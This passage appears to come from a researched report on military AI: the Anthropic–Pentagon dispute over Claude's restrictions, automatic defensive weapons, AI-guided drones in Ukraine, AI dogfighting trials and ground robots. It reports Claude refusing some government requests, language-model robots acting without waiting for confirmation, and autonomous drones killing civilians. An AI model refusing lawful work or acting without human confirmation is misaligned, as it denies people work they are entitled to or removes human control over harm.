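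Some prominent Chinese researchers regard this work as a route to general intelligence. Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, argues that an intelligent agent needs to perceive and act in a world and pursue its own goals, and he doubts that larger language models will be enough. His view is close to Brooks's embodiment thesis. But the official policies are civilian and mostly concern factories, services and dangerous work, and a government can want a large robot industry without having a view on what intelligence requires. An army could use the same motors and software, but it is not clear from these policies what the Chinese armed forces expect from the technology.

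### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a legal dispute arose over the reliability of general-purpose AI. The Pentagon had begun using Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, in March 2025. That September it insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic said in a court filing that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

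Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a $200 million contract, and the Pentagon refused to accept limits from a private supplier. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington.

Anthropic says that today's AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The claim is about current methods and leaves open whether later models could do it. Recent robot tests give it some support. In Butter-Bench, for example, the language models seldom waited for confirmation of a delivery, and one drove its robot over the edge of some stairs. Those tests used 2025 models in an office, so they show what kinds of mistake to expect, but not how often a weapon would make them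 in 2026.

But the restriction is broader than the argument for it. A model unfit to pick out fighters in a town might be adequate for identifying missiles over an empty sea. Anthropic could reply that a contract is a poor place to make such distinctions, and that nobody needs a language model to shoot down missiles, since simpler software has done so for decades.

The Pentagon's main argument is that private companies should not constrain military action. In its view, Congress and the department's own rules determine which weapons are acceptable, and Directive 3000.09 would require tests and usually senior approval before Claude could control one. The Pentagon therefore sees a supplier that reserves the right to refuse as taking over part of a decision that belongs to the government. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions made it uncertain how the Pentagon could use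 Claude and risked disabling military systems during operations (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026).

The Pentagon also complained about reliability. PJ Media's opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will do a lawful job when asked. Anthropic worries that a model will attack when it should not. That problem and the Pentagon's concern about wrongful refusals both arise because, as JASON described in 2017, nobody can fully check in advance what a large neural network will do.

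In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that the company's technology was "no riskier to the national security than any other 'black box' artificial intelligence model". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but found it had punished Anthropic for criticism. She also noted that, shortly before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology. The armed forces had kept using Claude during their bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

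On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The law in the California case was about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The law in the Washington case covers anyone who could disrupt or manipulate how a system operates, and the majority held that a supplier's motives do not matter. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused its terms, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

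Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely choose targets. The Pentagon's case rests on its authority to make that judgement, and Anthropic's on the rule that the government may not punish a company for its views. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

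## What combat and military trials have shown

Weapons that find a target by themselves have been in combat for over eighty years. In September 1943 German submarines began firing torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The crew decided when to fire and roughly where to aim, and the torpedo found the ship. The torpedoes needed no intelligence to do this, and they were easy to fool. The Allies were soon towing noise-makers behind their ships for the torpedoes to chase instead.

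### Weapons that follow simple rules

The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, entered service in 1980. Once a sailor has switched it to automatic, it searches for anything flying towards the ship and fires if the object's speed and path fall within set limits. In January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement that had come within about a mile of the ship. A missile flying at the speed of an airliner covers a mile in under seven seconds, which leaves little time for a person to approve the shot.

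The rules are crude, though. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that reflect radar, to confuse an Iraqi missile. A nearby American frigate's Phalanx, set to automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds.

Human approval does not always correct such mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were much too general, and that the army had trained the Patriot's crew to react quickly and trust the system.

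All these weapons work best where nearly everything that fits their targeting rule is hostile, as with fast objects heading for a warship on the open sea. The war in Ukraine has extended this kind of autonomy to places with houses, lorries and people.

### What the software does in Ukraine

People still fly most of the attack drones in Ukraine by watching a camera picture over a radio link. Russian jamming often cuts the link just before impact, so many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes it in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator marks a target in the picture, and software follows it for the last seconds of the flight, even if the link is lost. Some drones can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing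 what their cameras see with stored maps. Zhluktenko says that every system in use keeps a person substantially involved, especially in choosing the target.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack. Russian drone operators were thought to be hiding in abandoned warehouses near the border village of Borysivka. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. A third pilot used a Bumblebee, which has guidance software. His navigator checked the picture against a digital map, and the pilot locked onto the target and handed control to the software. The drone lost contact near the ground but kept flying and exploded against an outside wall. Nobody knows whether it hurt anyone, though the pilot expected the Russians to move.

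The software succeeded at its task of reaching a point that a person had chosen. It did not have to recognize a warehouse or determine who was inside. The Russian drones that attacked the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 apparently did more of the job autonomously.

| Part of the mission | Ordinary piloted drone | Drone with target lock | Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the area | Person | Person, sometimes with software | Software |
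| Choosing the target | Person | Person | Software, looking for a type of object that people had chosen |
| Final approach | Person | Software | Software |

*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes the attack, drawing on a New York Times report. The drones were out of their operators' control, and their developers had trained them to recognise fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people who were running for shelter, killing three. Moffett, who has written a book on military algorithms, calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. On his account, the drone killed them because it flew badly, so better target recognition would not have saved them. He also argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets, a human decision that better software would not correct, probably amounts to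 a war crime.

The most widely quoted success rates come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. CSIS also describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, a figure Breaking Defense (2025) repeated, but that is true only if the earlier rate was about 20%. A rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold.

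Either way, the figures do not come from a controlled test like Toyota's. Crews may save their better drones for targets they expect to hit, or for those that ordinary drones have already missed, as at Borysivka. The benefit must also depend heavily on the jamming, because a good pilot with a clear signal has little need for target lock. The figures also count any hit as a success, so the Bumblebee strike at Borysivka would count even if the warehouse was empty.

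Other figures show how widely the armed forces use the technology, but give less evidence of how well it works. The Bumblebee's maker claimed more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, reports that Ukraine launched over 10,000 Hornets, attack drones with a range of more than 200 km, in the three months to September 2026, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. The report relies on one unnamed defence source, who gave no success rate. Janes' reference book says the Hornet can find, track and attack targets autonomously, but Zhluktenko says a person picks the target for such drones. Both may be accurate, since armies do not have to use every function a weapon has.

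AI guidance is also helping to shoot drones down. Maria Varenikova of the New York Times, in an article that JL (2026) reposted in June, counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November on the Shahed-type drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Russia launches thousands of these a month, so the AI-assisted strikes have stopped only a tiny share. But the task, like ship defence, suits a narrow system because few other things in the night sky over Ukraine resemble a Shahed.

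Russia is automating too. According to *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, an article in the Russian magazine Expert, the state company Rostec announced in November 2025 that it was mass-producing camera systems for strike drones that detect targets with a neural network. The announcement does not show how well the systems work at the front.

In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on these subjects, credits several innovations with reversing recent Russian gains. They include greater autonomy to counter jamming, but also longer-range weapons and Ukraine's success in the Black Sea, so nobody can say how much autonomy contributed by itself.

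### AI pilots

A fighter pilot does much more than a drone that follows a marked lorry for a few seconds. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another at close range, using only guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset.

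The conditions favoured the program. It received the exact position and movement of its opponent, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from imperfect sensors. It often attacked head-on, which American pilots are not allowed to do in training because they might collide. Five fights against one person is also a small sample. A pilot good enough to win 45% of the time would still lose all five fights about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

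DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that computer programs can fly. AI programs first controlled it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, first defending and then attacking. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any moment, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights.

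These flights showed something the simulation could not, that a program trained by trial and error in a simulator could fly a real jet without endangering it. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software that the aircraft depends on to fly. DARPA and the Air Force did not publish who won the fights, so the flights are evidence that the programs were safe under supervision, but not that they outflew people. Besides being there for emergencies, the safety pilots allowed the team to try programs that nobody would have trusted with an empty aircraft.

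Moravec's paradox helps to explain why such a prestigious job was so open to automation. People find dogfighting very hard because they must quickly calculate angles, speeds and energy while their bodies are under heavy strain. A computer does these calculations easily, and the aircraft makes no contact with objects or the ground during the fight. A program could be the best dogfighter in the world and still be unable to decide whether an unidentified aircraft is an enemy, a defector or an airliner with a broken radio. The trials did not test this ability, because people had settled the other aircraft's identity beforehand.

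### Robots on the ground

Ground robots have also fought in Ukraine, mostly under remote control. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with ground vehicles and drones and no infantry. In July 2025 another brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. By its account, one ground robot had blown up at their shelter and a second was approaching when they held up a sign saying they wanted to give up. A drone then led them to Ukrainian lines. This is a case of the problem Arkin and Sharkey argued about, but it does not settle their argument, because people watching through the cameras read the sign.

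*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper, notes that the Estonian THeMIS, a tracked vehicle with autonomous navigation and possibly autonomous targeting, has been used on the battlefield in Ukraine. This doesn't show that it drove or aimed by itself there. A vehicle that can navigate alone may still be remotely controlled for the whole war, for instance because its owners don't want to lose an expensive machine to a driving error.

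Remote control works badly on the ground. Russia tested the Uran-9, a small unmanned tank, in Syria in 2018. Russian military researchers later reported that its operators lost contact with it seventeen times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, and that its control range among buildings was only a few hundred metres. Aerial drones lose contact too, but usually with only a few seconds left to fly, while a ground vehicle may still have to drive for hours.

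How long a machine must operate without help matters a great deal. Suppose its software makes a serious mistake once an hour on average. The chance of such a mistake is about 0.3% in the last ten seconds of a drone's flight and about 98% on a vehicle's four-hour supply run, so software that is excellent in the drone would be useless in the vehicle. DARPA's slow progress off road suggests that the vehicle's software would also have the harder job, since it has to judge mud, wire, rubble and ditches.

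There is even less evidence about humanoid soldiers. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* repeats a Financial Times report of November 2026 that the American start-up Foundation Future Industries was in talks to supply Israel with up to 1,000 Phantom MK-1 humanoids. The robots would operate in Gaza's tunnels and possibly fight. Mike LeBlanc, the company's president, argues that such a robot could spare a soldier from kicking in a door that might have a gunman behind it.

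Talks about a sale don't show how well a robot works, and a tunnel would be among the hardest places to start using one. Radio signals travel poorly underground, so a two-legged robot without a cable would have to do much of its own navigation over debris in the dark. LeBlanc's argument also applies to a cheap, remote-controlled tracked robot, if it can open the door. Common Dreams adds that China has developed packs of robot dogs that carry rifles, but film of one firing would not show whether software or a person was aiming.

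### The AI100 finding

On 10 November 2026 Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *AI Goes Mainstream*, the third of its five-yearly reports. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve, which included Toby Walsh, who had surveyed roboticists in 2017 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). One of the report's twelve main findings is that military AI has gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

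beppegrillo.it's *“L’intelligenza artificiale corre più veloce dei governi”, l’allarme di Stanford*, a post on an Italian politician's blog, says the panel also found that algorithms had already made targeting decisions for lethal weapons with no human directly involved. A blog is a weak source for this, but the claim fits the reports from Zaporizhzhia.

"Military AI" covers much more than robots. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the Maven Smart System, American software that combines information from many sources on one screen. Its tools identify and track objects and people, propose courses of action, match weapons to targets and estimate harm to civilians. None of this requires a robot, so the finding is not by itself evidence that fighting robots have become capable. Part of the transformation has taken place in offices. The Carnegie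 Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, similarly says that both command software and cheap, semi-autonomous drones are reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East.

The panel's finding may be compatible with *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 analysis by the American Institute for the Study of War. It found that Russia and Ukraine were mostly adding machine learning for specific tasks to their drones, such as homing on a target or recognising an image, along with some limited AI, and were still working towards drones run completely by AI. The findings differ partly because they are 17 months apart, a long time in this war. Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs, says that AI guidance spread through short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range ones only in 2026. The institute was also judging how much of the drone's job AI did, while the panel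 was judging how much AI had changed war. Software that does only a specific task can still change a war considerably if it solves a problem that was wasting most of an army's drones.

### Jamming, deception and unfamiliar scenes

According to Trench Art, AI guidance has largely solved the problem of jamming. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, reports that autonomous drones from American start-ups made many errors in Ukraine and that basic jamming easily defeated them. Both could be right, because "autonomous" covers drones of very different quality. Jamming has little effect on a drone that needs only its camera in the last few seconds of flight, but a drone that relies on satellite signals to reach the area can get lost long before it has to recognize a target.

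An enemy can also fool the software that a robot uses to recognise people. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA spent six days training a robot's software to detect people by having US Marines walk around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight, although a human sentry would have noticed the two Marines giggling under the box. The software had learned what a walking person looks like, so it missed people who moved differently or disguised themselves.

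This was one informal test, and engineers could have added somersaults to the training data soon afterwards. Ukrainian developers regularly retrain their software in a similar way. CSIS says that the software can identify targets despite decoys and camouflage that deceive people, and that it now recognises targets from an average of 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres. A Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda that it can detect targets a kilometre away that he might not see at all. But CSIS adds that the models need constant new data from the front because the enemy keeps changing its methods. The drones therefore adapt only as fast as people can collect images and retrain the models.

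In GZERO Media's *How AI is transforming warfare and the US military with Katrina Manson*, Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who spent years investigating Maven, says that algorithms fail when the battlefield changes. She adds that operators now click through AI recommendations so fast that they can hardly question them. If so, keeping a person in charge has the same weakness as it had with the Patriot in 2003. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, recommends testing military AI under battlefield conditions that were not in its training. Such tests would expose weaknesses like the robot's, but only under the conditions that testers think to try.

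The failures matter more as missions get longer and less specific. An expert interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, expects armies to need operators even in the medium term. He says a drone flying 200 km alone could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. In the same article, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does.

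Armies nevertheless have a strong reason to hand more decisions to software. According to Expert's article, the more drones one person supervises, the more often he must leave a decision to the software on board. This happens because people's attention is limited, and it would happen even if the software had not improved.

Commanders can sometimes narrow a broad mission by limiting its place and duration. Current software may be good enough to attack lorries on a road that civilians have stopped using. Drones ordered to stop supplies reaching a town would have to tell an ammunition lorry from one carrying bread, notice that the front line had moved, and recognise when an attack no longer served any purpose. Engineers might manage some of this by adding narrow programs, each trained for one part of the job, but no public trial has shown a weapon that can do all of it.
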